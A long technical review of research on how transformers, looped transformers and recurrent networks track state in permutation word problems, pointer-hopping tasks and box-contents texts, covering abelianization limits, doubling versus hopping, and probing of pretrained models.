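The models were half as accurate on SL(2,3) as on A4, which has the same abelianization but half as many states per class. S4 has as many elements as SL(2,3) but larger classes, and the models were less accurate on S4. Accuracy therefore depends on the size of the classes and not just the size of the group. The abelianization of A5 puts all 60 states in one class, so the models did no better than chance on A5.

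A fixed number of layers can track the exact state at any length for all the solvable groups in the table, so these models fell well short of what is possible in principle. For S5 and A5, 1/60 is also the limit that He and colleagues derived for fixed-depth circuits on long random sequences.

For S3 and S5, models that track only the abelianization beyond the frontier behave like the parity-first models of Li and colleagues. Zhang and Li usually got parity-first models when they trained from random weights. On S3, 26 of 32 models with the Pythia-160M design and 3 to 12 layers were parity-first after 10,000 training steps. On S5, 92 of 108 smaller models with 4 to 12 layers were parity-first, and none looked associative. But when Zhang and Li closely followed the training recipe of Li and colleagues on S3, two of three models with random starting weights learned the associative algorithm,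 as did a pretrained model.

### Counting without order

A model that counts how often each update occurs but ignores the order of the updates can work out the abelianization. Zhang and Li call such a model order-blind. They prove that, for sequences of three or more updates, an order-blind model can always get a property of the product right only if that property has the same value for every state in the same abelianization class.

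The proof compares two sequences that differ only in the order of their second and third updates:

$$xyz = (xzy)\,(y^{-1}z^{-1}yz).$$

An order-blind model must give the same answer for both products. They differ by a commutator, and since *x* can be anything, the property can't change when any state is multiplied by any commutator. The commutators generate the subgroup whose cosets are the abelianization classes, so the property is the same for all states in the same class.

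The counts can still make some states in a class more likely than others. If every update is the identity, for instance, the state is certain. For uniformly random updates from a finite group, Zhang and Li prove that this advantage disappears as the sequence gets longer. If *f* is the class size, the best accuracy that an order-blind model can reach after *t* updates is never below 1/*f* and never exceeds it by more than

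$$\frac{f-1}{f}\,\sqrt{(t+3)\,2^{-(t+1)}}.$$

After 17 updates, the advantage is less than 0.9 percentage points for any finite group, and often much less. For S3, the best order-blind accuracy is about 63% after three updates, 38% after eight and 33.5% after 17. The models in the table were therefore about as accurate as the best possible order-blind model.

To check whether the models ignored order, Zhang and Li shuffled the updates before each prediction and compared the output distributions before and after. They used a measure that is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. In 28 models covering seven groups, the average difference beyond the exact frontier was between 0.001 and 0.016 bits. Within the frontier, shuffling changed the predictions substantially.

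The models may still have been merging despite these results. A model that holds the parity of the state and the product of the last 16 updates would pass the same test at position 30. Shuffling would change that product, but the product doesn't help predict the state without the earlier updates, so the output should stay the same. Only a test of the model's internal vectors could show whether it still computes segment products at these positions.

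### More training and longer sequences

Much longer training barely helped on S4. Zhang and Li trained one model for five million steps, or 1.28 billion sequences, and its exact frontier never went above 10 and ended at 9. Over positions 17 to 100, the model got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it chose the correct state 8.28% of the time, close to the one in twelve expected from guessing among states of that parity. Its accuracy on the S3 quotient never reached 34.1%, and knowing only the parity would give 33.3%.

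Training went further on D4, but the gains didn't last. One run of five million steps reached a frontier of 37 after about three million, then fell back to 21. At one point, its accuracy on the abelianization class also dropped to 68% before recovering.

Progress may be slow because the corrections from different training examples cancel out. For example, four A4 sequences might differ only in their first update and end in the four different states of one class. If the model can't tell the sequences apart, each one pushes it toward a different answer. On average, they push it toward giving the four states equal probability, which it already does.

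Zhang and Li measured this in nine models trained on A4, SL(2,3) and S4. At position 40, the combined correction from such a set of sequences was only 0.8% to 3.3% as large as it would have been without cancellation. Changing the corrections during training did not move the frontier forward, so they leave open whether cancellation limits the models.

Marchetti and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Their theory of two-layer networks breaks a group down into its irreducible representations, the simplest ways of writing its members as matrices. One-dimensional representations depend only on the abelianization class, while larger ones carry information about the order of the updates. They prove that their networks learn the representations one at a time and favour those with fewer dimensions, and that this bias grows with sequence length. If each group member has its own input, a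 real two-dimensional representation scores 0.71 times as much as a one-dimensional one for two updates and 1/16 as much for nine.

Zhang and Li tested whether this score could explain their results. They combined S3 with addition modulo 3 and chose an input encoding that gave the modulo-3 number and the order-dependent part of S3 equal scores at every length. Transformers trained on this group still tracked the number at least 98.6% of the time and got the parity of the S3 part right, but they did no better than chance at picking among the three remaining states. The score alone therefore can't explain what these transformers learned. This doesn't refute the theory, which covers a different kind of network and assumes that the scores differ.

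Network design affected the frontier more than it affected accuracy beyond it. On D4, four-layer versions of GPT-2 and Llama tracked between 15 and 24 updates, while Pythia-style models with up to six layers and a similar amount of training tracked at most 12. Part of the difference may be because Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, so each merge takes more layers. Beyond the frontier, when any of these models had the right class, its answer was correct about half the time, as expected for D4.

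Past the training length, the models start getting the class wrong too. Over positions 101 to 128, the S4 model trained for five million steps scored 4.4%, close to the 4.2% expected by chance. Two A4 models trained for as many steps scored 18% and 20%, down from about 25% near the end of the training length.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports similar failures for a standard transformer on sequences of swaps in S5. After 256 swaps, it predicted the final state 0.85% of the time, and chance is 0.83%. If every update exchanges two objects, the parity alternates, and a model that guessed among the states with the right parity would score 1.7%. On sequences of 512 swaps, the transformer's average accuracy across all positions was 9.3%, about what it would score by getting the first 44 states right and guessing the rest. Larger models may not solve the problem. *What Makes Recurrence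 Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that enlarging transformers with a fixed number of layers extended their range much less than adding recurrence did.

### Models that learned more than the abelianization

Some of Zhang and Li's transformers did track a quotient in which order matters. These were three-layer models based on GPT-2, with a width of 512, trained on only some of the updates in each group. One trained on the odd permutations of S4 and learned the S3 quotient. It got the full state right for the first six updates and the S3 class almost always right for the first 20. By position 100, its class accuracy had fallen to 72%. When it had the right class, it chose the correct state 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among the four states in each class.

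This happened in five of 21 runs across seven groups. Two of the others were on the symmetries of a 15-sided polygon, and two were on a group of 16 elements called Q16. In the three runs that had clearly learned such a quotient, shuffling the updates changed the predicted class distribution by 0.24 to 0.54 bits, so these models used the order of the updates. They may not have merged segments, though, because the S3 quotient also has a two-layer solution based on parity and a signed count.

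Limiting the updates can also make exact tracking much easier. If the only updates in D4 are a quarter-turn and one reflection, a model can find the state from three parities: the number of quarter-turns, the number of reflections, and the number of quarter-turns in even-numbered places. The third parity is even for a quarter-turn followed by a reflection and odd for the reverse order, because the quarter-turn moves from first place to second.

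Three-layer models trained on these two updates tracked the state with at least 99.9% accuracy over 100 updates. To see how, Zhang and Li replaced the activations at odd-numbered positions with those from another sequence, which differed in two updates, one at an odd position and one at an even position. The predictions moved toward the state that the odd change alone would produce. A model that relied on the products of prefixes would not have separated the two changes. High accuracy on a small set of updates is therefore weak evidence of merging.

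A steep drop in accuracy just past the training length doesn't show that a model has run out of merges, because it can also occur in models that seem to count. Zhang and Li trained four-layer models on the integer Heisenberg group, where the state includes two ordinary counts and a third number that depends on the order of the updates. The updates are *a*, *b* and their inverses. Each *b* adds the current net count of *a*'s to the third number, and each inverse of *b* subtracts it. The models got all three numbers right about 93% of the time at position 100, but only 27% to 37% of the time over positions 101 to 128. Other tests suggest that they relied on running counts of the *a*'s.

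### What merging requires

Quotients also matter because a model that merges partial information about segments can't use just any set of classes. Suppose a model stores a summary *s*(*g*) of each product *g*, and the summaries of two adjacent segments are enough to find the summary of their combined product. Let *n* be any permutation with the same summary as the identity, *e*. Replacing *n* with *e* in a longer product then leaves the summary unchanged, so for every *g*,

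$$s(gng^{-1}) = s(geg^{-1}) = s(e).$$

The permutations that share a summary with the identity therefore form a normal subgroup, and the classes form a quotient.

A model that applies one update at a time can use more kinds of summary, because it always has the next update in full and only needs to summarize the state. For any subgroup *H*, it can summarize the state *q* by the coset *Hq*, since (*Hq*)*x* = *H*(*qx*) for every update *x*.

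In a shell game with five cups, a player who follows the ball from the start can update its place after each swap without knowing which of 24 possible orders the other four cups are in. A player who joins halfway doesn't know where the ball is, so they have to remember where it would end up from every starting place. This is why summaries of separate stretches of the game can't be combined if each records only one destination.

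S5 has 156 subgroups, but only three are normal: the identity alone, A5 and S5 itself. A model that applies updates one at a time can therefore have many more levels of partial knowledge than one that merges summaries.

Recurrent networks used some of these other levels during training. Zhang and Li trained two-layer LSTMs and GRUs, another kind of recurrent network, with about as many parameters as their transformers. One LSTM learned S5 by following first one object, then two, then three:

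| Objects followed | States left | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy | Training steps in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4.2% | 4.1–4.2% | 400 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7% | 16.4–17.0% | 900 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 48–51% | 1,200 |

In each stage, more than 99% of the model's wrong answers still put the objects it was tracking in the right places. The model never went through a stage of tracking only parity, and it could track all five objects after fewer than 4,000 training steps.

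The contrast is clearest on A5, whose only quotients are itself and the trivial group. All six recurrent networks trained at suitable learning rates went through a stage in which they tracked only two of the five objects. Those two objects can be placed in 20 ways, and each placement is consistent with three even permutations, so accuracy was near one third. In four of the networks, the average hidden states for the 20 placements lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each update rotated one average onto another.

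Standard transformers showed no such stages. Zhang and Li took 41 trained models covering nine groups and sorted the states by how similar the models' output distributions were, without assuming any particular subgroup. In 38 models, the classes were those of the abelianization, and in the other three, each state formed its own class. They also checked five transformers every 50 steps during training on S5. All five reached the parity stage, as most of the recurrent networks had, but none ever showed classes that can't be merged.

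This is only weak evidence that transformers merge summaries, because a model that counts updates without merging anything also produces the classes of the abelianization. The few models that learned a more detailed quotient would be better test cases, but for S3 there is also a solution that needs no merging. Zhang and Li caution that the algebra doesn't show how a network carries out the computation, and that their comparison doesn't prove that transformers can't learn other classes.

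Some recurrent models also learned only part of the group structure. GRUs trained on S5 at a higher learning rate stayed at the parity stage. Mamba-2, a recent linear recurrent model, often learned the abelianization of D4, A4 and S4 and then guessed within the classes, as the transformers did.

One modified transformer learned classes that can't be merged. Zhang and Li fed the output of its last layer at each position back into the first layer at the next position, and trained it on S4. For several thousand training steps, it could identify which of the three pairings 12|34 had become, but not what the other two had become. That leaves eight possible states, and its accuracy was close to one in eight. This stage appeared again when they restarted training from the same initial weights, but not in two runs with different initial weights.

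## Models that repeat the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can gain depth without adding weights. In theory, it can track state by combining partial results, using a number of passes that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. A trained model might instead use its extra passes to apply one update after another. Pointer-following tasks help distinguish the two strategies.

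### Hopping and squaring

Suppose each of ten places has a pointer to another, and the pointers form a cycle:

A → D → H → B → I → E → J → C → G → F → A

A model can go eight steps from D by moving one step at a time, through H, B, I, E, J, C and G to F. This takes eight lookups in a row.

It can also square the map three times. Each round replaces every place's pointer with the pointer of the place it points to. D points to H and H points to B, so after one round D points to B. After the second round each pointer goes four steps, and after the third it goes eight.

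| From | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | D | I | G | H | J | A | F | B | E | C |
| 2 steps | H | E | F | B | C | D | A | I | J | G |
| 4 steps | I | C | D | E | F | B | H | J | G | A |
| 8 steps | G | D | E | F | B | C | J | A | H | I |

Squaring takes 30 lookups instead of eight, but the ten lookups in a round can run at the same time. If the number of steps isn't a power of two, the model uses only some of the pointers. Five is 1 + 4, so the model follows a one-step pointer from D to H and a four-step pointer from H to J. The table's four rows are enough for any number of steps up to 15.

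Squaring is merging in the special case where every update is the same permutation. A model can also merge different permutations by following pointers. Suppose each position stores the merged updates for a segment ending there, along with a pointer to the position just before that segment. Position 7 starts with $a_7$ and a pointer to position 6. On the first pass it fetches $a_6$ and a pointer to position 5 from position 6. On the second it fetches $a_4a_5$ and a pointer to position 3 from position 5, and on the third it fetches $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ from position 3. The distance to the fetched position doubles with each pass, but every pass follows the same instruction. A looped model could therefore merge with a small block if it can look up positions by number.

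A causal mask can make squaring harder. If a prompt lists the pointers in random order, A's pointer may come before D's, and then A's position can't read D's. The model could store the combined pointer at the later of the two positions, but it would have to match pointers in both directions and store several at some positions. Hopping avoids this problem because the question comes at the end of the prompt, where the model can read the whole list.

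### Doubling with separate layers

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses a task whose pointers always lead backwards, so the causal mask doesn't block them. On each hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter right after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the final a leads to the b after the previous a. That b leads to the c after the previous b, so the answer after two hops is c.

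They proved that a transformer can make *k* hops with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the first layer each position reads the letter before it, in the second it finds its pointer, and each further layer doubles the number of hops. They also proved that depth has to grow with log *k* unless the model is very wide. This lower bound assumes a conjecture that parallel computers with limited memory need about log *N* rounds of communication to tell one cycle of *N* nodes from two cycles of *N*/2 nodes.

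Sanford and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Two-layer models were accurate up to about 1 hop, and each additional layer roughly doubled that limit, to about 16 hops with six layers. The theorem allows 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 hops for models with two to six layers. A six-layer model that found its first pointer in the second layer and then made one hop per layer could make only five hops.

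The attention patterns also suggest doubling. For 16 hops, a model that doubled exactly would attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back in layers 2 to 6. In the trained six-layer model, Sanford and colleagues found heads in those layers that attended mostly 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. They didn't test whether changing these patterns changed the answer. The strings contained only four different letters, and the models' vectors had more entries than the strings had characters, so the models could have got some answers without following pointers.

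With just 1,000 training strings, none of these transformers learned to double. A six-layer model seemed to solve three hops by attending one hop back in each of its last three layers. So a transformer with separate layers can also learn to take one hop per layer, at least when the chain is short and the model has more layers than it needs.

Saparov and colleagues trained graph-search models that merge sets of reachable points, which is a second case of doubling. They removed the causal mask so that every connection in the graph could attend to every other. Their six-layer model learned to find goals up to 20 steps away, farther than it could reach by searching one step per layer, even from both ends.

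In the model trained on a balanced mix of distances, chains of merges explained 92% to 99% of the examples, depending on the test set. Between 69% and 86% of the merges combined the largest sets available. A model trained only on distances up to 12 learned to merge but did not learn a rule that keeps doubling. It also handled distances of 13 and 14 but failed beyond that, although six exact doublings would reach 64.

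Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models 14 times for each graph size, on 236 million examples. The share of successful runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew towards 50 points. For graphs of up to 31 points, enlarging the model from about one million to 60 million parameters did not consistently reduce the number of examples it needed.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for failures of this kind in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can decide whether two points are connected at distances up to $3^L$. Each layer can triple the distance because attention can check whether two points' sets of neighbours overlap, which doubles the distance, and then copy the other point's set, which extends it again. If most training graphs are within this limit, the model learns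 the exact method. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. But an eight-layer model could cover any path among 50 points just by doubling the distance at each layer, so this limit doesn't explain the failures of Saparov and colleagues' models.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that when a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers writes out a search step by step, it can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead to choose each move. Six layers give nine steps and ten layers give 129. Their proof that training finds a search method covers only two-layer models, which don't use this doubling.

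### One hop at a time in looped models

Looped models trained on a similar task mostly hop. Sesodia and colleagues gave their models the pointers of a 16-place cycle in random order, a starting place and a number of hops from 1 to 15. They compared a four-layer block repeated eight times with an untied 32-layer transformer. Both apply 32 layers to each input, but the untied model has eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many runs reached at least 80% accuracy for every number of hops.

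| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 passes | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The looped model therefore learns over a wider range of learning rates, but the untied model can learn the task too. Besides repeating its layers, the looped model differed from the untied one by receiving a signal for the number of the current pass and starting with some of its weights at zero. Without the signal, three of four looped runs still solved the task.

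On a 16-place cycle, 15 hops forward lead to the same place as one hop backward, so no question needs more than eight hops. Sesodia and colleagues removed this shortcut by using 32 places. The three looped runs then solved up to six, zero and one hops, and all three untied runs solved up to one. Four rounds of squaring and lookup are enough for 15 hops, so neither kind of model had learned to use its 32 layers that way.

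To see how the models reached their answers, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes at the position just before the answer. For questions with four hops, these are the first layers at which a probe could read each place clearly, in one run of each kind:

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
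| Untied, trained to answer at earlier layers too | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model's places appear in order, one hop at a time. The third hop is the most informative, because a model that squares its pointers can go from two hops to four without computing the third.

The untied model is harder to interpret. Its places also appear in order, but only after 25 layers in which the probes detected none of them. It may have used those layers to combine pointers at the positions that list them, which the probes didn't cover, or it may have started hopping late.

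The looped models adjusted their pace to the number of passes. For eight hops, Sesodia and colleagues compared three ways of dividing up 32 layers:

- With a two-layer block and 16 passes, two of three runs made about one hop per pass and finished by pass 12.
- With a four-layer block and eight passes, the models also made about one hop per pass, though the first hop took two passes and a later pass made two hops.
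- With an eight-layer block and four passes, the models made several hops in some passes and finished in the last one.

An eight-layer block has room for several ordinary hops, so a model that makes several hops in a pass isn't necessarily doubling. All three designs used about three or four layers per hop. In the exceptional run with 16 passes, the model answered 99% of the questions correctly, but the probes never found hops 2 to 7. The model could have used another method in that run.

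On a 16-place cycle, 12 hops forward lead to the same place as four hops backward. One test rules out this backward shortcut in a looped model with 16 passes. Probes could read all 12 places on the forward route but couldn't clearly read those on the backward route.

The patching evidence is less clear. Swapping states between prompts with the same cycle worked as expected, but Sesodia and colleagues also copied vectors between prompts with different cycles. If the vectors held only the current place, the model should have continued from there along the pointers in the prompt that received the vector. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, and at most 19% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The vectors may also have held information specific to the original prompt, such as where the next pointer was in the list.

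These models were causal and their pointers were in random order, which makes squaring awkward with or without a loop. The order of the pointers may therefore partly explain the contrast with Sanford and colleagues' models.

### The same weights can take different steps

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained 17 looped models on a similar task with ten places and up to eight hops. Each model ran a two-layer block six or eight times, and only the final answer counted in training. After each pass through the block, Wu and colleagues recorded how far along the cycle the model's most common answer was.

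An answer that moved by doubling would be 1, 2, 4 and then 8 places from the start. None of the 17 models showed this pattern. In fourteen, the answer moved ahead one or two places at a time, sometimes with pauses. Since the block has two layers, two places per pass is only one place per layer. In the other three models, the answer jumped seven or eight places at once, so these readings don't show how it got there.

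However, repeating the same weights doesn't force a model to take equal steps. After a trained model had finished its six passes through the block, Wu and colleagues inserted a small linear layer and ran the block once more, without changing the block's weights. They trained one version of the layer to move the answer one place further and another to move it two places. The first succeeded 99.6% of the time and the second 98.2%.

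The two versions worked largely by changing where the block attended. In three models, Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention weights from the two-place version into the one-place version, which raised the share of answers two places ahead from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying them the other way raised the share of answers one place ahead from 0.5% to 78.5%.

A block's training also affects what it can do. Some models had to output the next place after every pass, while others only had to give the right final answer. An added linear layer could always move the models trained on every step by one place, but could move them by two places only 13% of the time. It could move the models trained on the final answer by one place 67% of the time and by two places 51% of the time. A looped model that learns to move one place at a time may therefore not learn the longer steps that doubling requires.

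Experiments on language models address the more general question of whether every pass does the same thing. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) estimated how small changes to a vector affect later vectors on average in two pretrained looped models, Huginn and Ouro. These effects, measured relative to the end of each pass, were almost identical from pass to pass in Huginn and roughly similar in Ouro. This doesn't show whether the models hop or double, because doubling also repeats one operation, squaring.

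### A frontier on permutation sequences

Zhang and colleagues tested looped transformers on the word problem. Most of their models ran a two-layer block a set number of times and were required to output the state at every position. The researchers checked which states were correct after each pass.

The frontier of correct states moved along the sequence at a constant speed, which depended on how many passes the model had in training. With *n* passes for *n* updates, the frontier moved one position per pass. With half as many passes, it moved two positions per pass.

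| Passes for *n* updates | Speed needed | Speed on S4 | Speed on A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| *n* | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *n*/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| *n*/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

At their fastest on S4, the models handled two updates per layer, so they must have combined some updates. They may have first merged short runs of neighbouring updates and then applied the merged results one after another. This would mix the two strategies, but the number of passes would still grow in proportion to the sequence length.

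The best test of doubling is a set of models with only ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 3 passes for *n* updates. For 32 updates, this gives eight passes, and merging pairs would take five. On S4, the models still advanced only about two positions per pass. With 32 updates, the smallest models got 69% of the states right on average after eight passes, 97% after 16, and 85% after 32. Merging pairs could therefore have improved their accuracy at eight passes.

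Zhang and colleagues also replaced vectors at single positions between passes. The damage spread only to later positions that the frontier hadn't yet passed. The boundary between damaged and undamaged positions moved at the speed they had measured from the answers. This is good evidence that the frontier reflects the computation and not just when each answer becomes readable.

Four A5 models that had learned to move one position per pass doubled their speed when Zhang and colleagues retrained them with logarithmically few passes, but none switched to a scan. Training on A5 from scratch with *n* passes succeeded in only eight of 22 runs, so starting from a working model also made learning more reliable.

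Merrill and Sabharwal's looped scan needs an eight-layer block. Most of Zhang and colleagues' models had only two layers per block and no positional encoding, so a scan may have been hard for them to represent. The pointer version of merging is much simpler to implement if positions have addresses, so Zhang and colleagues gave some models learned position vectors. These models also developed a frontier, which makes it less likely that missing addresses were the only obstacle.

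They conclude that sharing weights steers training from a parallel scan to a sequential method. For the untied models, however, they measured only accuracy. All the models in this comparison ran 12 layers on each input. On sequences of 64 updates, twice the longest length in training, the averages were:

| Task | Fully shared weights | Untied, same width | Untied, same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
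| S4 | 21% | 26% | 15% |
| A5 | 10% | 15% | 5% |

At the same width, the untied models did slightly better than the tied ones. They did worse only when Zhang and colleagues made them narrower to match the tied models' number of parameters. These differences don't show that the two kinds of model used different algorithms.

### Designs that make merging easier

A looped model must also preserve its partial results from one pass to the next. Zemtsov and colleagues started from a design that shrinks each coordinate of the residual stream by its own factor between passes. Repeated shrinking distorts the stored vectors because some coordinates fade faster than others. They instead divided the coordinates into two groups and rotated and shrank each group as a whole, which preserves the angles between vectors within a group.

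They trained both designs with a varying number of passes, up to 32, and tested them on the final state after 128 updates. They measured accuracy on this state when the model got the earlier states right.

| Task | Design | 16 passes | 32 passes | 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Separate shrinking | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| A5 | Rotation in two groups | 81% | 89% | 93% |
| S5 | Separate shrinking | 40% | 53% | 60% |
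| S5 | Rotation in two groups | 71% | 81% | 84% |

To finish 128 updates in 16 passes, a model has to cover at least eight per pass on average. It could merge partial results or work through the updates in order, several per pass, and the scores are consistent with both. If each pass exactly merged pairs of partial results, the number of updates each result covers would double every time, so seven passes would be enough and later ones would add nothing. But the scores rose steadily up to 48 passes, which suggests that the models did not double that number with every pass.

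Most of the improvement came from making coordinates fade at shared rates, not from the rotation. On A5 with 32 passes, using two shared rates without rotation raised accuracy from 69% to 81%. Storing partial results reliably therefore matters even if the model doesn't merge them as efficiently as possible.

A more direct approach is to build the merging pattern into the architecture, as Chi and colleagues did in 2023 with RegularGPT. Its layers share weights, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. In each layer, a position attends only to itself and to earlier positions at a fixed interval, which widens from one layer to the next. If each position combines two vectors, the intervals are 1, 2, 4 and so on, as in the associative algorithm.

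RegularGPT learned parity and other tasks that a finite automaton can solve. Its design fixes where each position reads from, so the model only has to learn how to combine what it reads. An ordinary looped transformer has to learn both where to read and how to combine, and its block must also read from further away on each pass.

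## Pretrained models following objects described in text

Li and colleagues trained all their models on permutation sequences, including the ones that read English instructions. Their results therefore leave open whether a language model without this training merges updates when it reads ordinary text. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) reported that the team planned to test such models on code and stories.

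Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested three pretrained models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They concluded that the models gather the relevant facts from the text in parallel when the question arrives, rather than building up a state.

### Four hypotheses about seven boxes

The texts are like those in Fagnou and colleagues' boxes task, with seven numbered boxes and up to 12 operations ("put", "remove" or "move"). Each text ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, such as "Box 1 contains the", instead of a question about every box. Suppose the key starts in Box 0 and the cup in Box 1. After "Put the hat into Box 1" and "Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1", the model should list the cup, the hat and the key.

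Tang and colleagues studied CodeLlama-13B in most detail, Llama-3.1-70B on texts with several operations, and Gemma-2-2B on single operations. They used linear probes to separate four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What the probes should find |
|---|---|
| The model updates every box as it reads | The contents of all boxes, whichever one the question names |
| The model collects facts about one box once the question names it | The contents of that box only |
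| At the last token, the model applies the operations one after another | Earlier states of the box in earlier layers |
| At the last token, the model combines the operations in parallel | Earlier and final states in about the same layers |

Two sets of probes tested the first two hypotheses. One predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted whether the object was in the queried box. Both used the model's hidden state at the last token, "the". For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes scored below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5.

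The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. Most objects are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "no" would also score well. Tang and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of the objects in the box that the probes found, and precision, the share of the probes' "yes" answers that were right. These are the results for CodeLlama-13B:

| Token | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
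|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last token | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first row is for the box that the operation has just changed. Its accuracy is almost the same as at the last token, but the other two columns show that the box's contents become much easier to read at the last token.

To test the other two hypotheses, Tang and colleagues trained probes at the last token to read what the queried box had contained after each earlier operation. The earlier states were most readable around the same layers as the final state, not in earlier ones. They were also less readable than the final state, as one would expect if the probes were picking up only the objects that the states had in common.

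This rules out a model that applies the operations one by one at the last token, but it doesn't rule out merging. In the associative algorithm, the last position never holds the earlier states, so these probes would fail there too.

The probes at the operations are better evidence against merging, because a scan would leave finished states at earlier positions. But they read only the last layer, and a state could be clearer in an earlier one. Tang and colleagues also trained probes to read the status of every object and box mentioned so far, but these did little better than chance. The usual limits of linear probes apply, but nothing in these results suggests a running state of all the boxes.

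A bigger problem is that the models were poor at the task. With no solved examples in the prompt, as in the probing experiments, CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 2% to 29% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% to 56% of the time. For the test of earlier states, Tang and colleagues kept only the texts that a model answered correctly, which may favour texts where simple retrieval works. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 57% to 91%, so a study using that prompt could look for the mechanism in a model that usually succeeds.

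### Fetching objects and suppressing them

Tang and colleagues used path patching, which traces the effect of one attention head on another, to find out how the models handle "put". Some heads in early layers record the object's position in the text at the box number next to it. When the question names that box, heads in the middle layers find the earlier mention of its number and pass the position on. Heads in later layers then attend to that position and copy the object. The models retrieve the initial contents of the boxes in a similar way, though some of the heads are different.

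Removal can't work this way because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a "remove" sentence and found that the removed object fell in the model's ranking of possible answers. It fell even when the question was about a different box from the one in the "remove" sentence, but it fell further when both were about the same box.

They propose that the model puts a suppression tag on the object. Probes could detect an object's removal at both its name and the box number in the sentence, but erasing this information brought the object back into the answer only when done at the name. The model therefore seems to rely on a tag that marks the object as removed without specifying the box.

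In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found another case of readable information that a model didn't always use. In Qwen3-32B, the vectors for one character in a list also encoded the previous character's traits. The model used this information to answer who came next, but not to answer which character had a given trait.

A tag without a box number gives the right answer in the original task because each object appears in only one box and never returns after its removal. It fails on a text like this one:

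*The key is in Box 0 and the cup is in Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1. Put the cup in Box 0. Box 0 contains the …*

The correct answer is the key and the cup. But the cup still has its tag from the first operation, so a model that suppresses every tagged object will list only the key.

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts of this kind and 300 for each of two other situations in which the tag should cause mistakes. In one, the text removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. In the other, two boxes contain the same kind of object and the text removes only one of them. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag repaired such a mistake:

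| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: errors | Llama-3.1-70B: errors | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Object removed and put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

CodeLlama-13B makes all three predicted mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B makes the first two less often and almost never makes the third, so it must use more than a permanent tag without a box number. Its repair rate in the last row is based on only about three errors. The first situation is a slightly unfair test, since a reader might assume the wrong box number is a typo and the object is gone.

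The repairs are good evidence that the tag causes many of the mistakes, but they are not a practical fix. Tang and colleagues erased the tag only where they already knew the model had gone wrong, and they report results for the layer that worked best. Erasing the tag after an ordinary removal would make the model list an object that is no longer there. Repairs are rarer for objects that return, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the model also has to put the operations in the right order.

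### Operations that name their objects

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those of Li and colleagues because the operations name the objects they affect. A short calculation supports this. If every operation is valid, an object must enter a box before it can leave, so the number of times it has entered the queried box minus the number of times it has left is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't.

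In the example above, the cup has entered Box 0 once and never left, for a sum of 1. It has entered Box 1 once, counting its initial placement, and left once, for a sum of 0. The order of the operations doesn't affect these sums, so a model could add up all the entries and exits at the last token without composing the operations. CodeLlama-13B's tag is a cruder shortcut that doesn't keep a separate sum for each box.

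This method doesn't work for "Swap the contents of Box 0 and Box 1". The sentence doesn't say which objects move, and the answer depends on all the earlier swaps that affected either box. If five boxes each hold one object, tracking a series of swaps is an S5 word problem written in English. Liu and Lee replaced each permutation in that word problem with a short, fixed series of swaps to prove that tracking shell-game videos with five or more cups is as hard as the word problem. The same substitution works for sentences about boxes.

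*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of update. Its harder sequences mix swaps of two variables with assignments of new values. A matching easier version replaces each swap with an assignment that states the value the variable would have received. Both versions have the same number of variables, with updates in the same positions.

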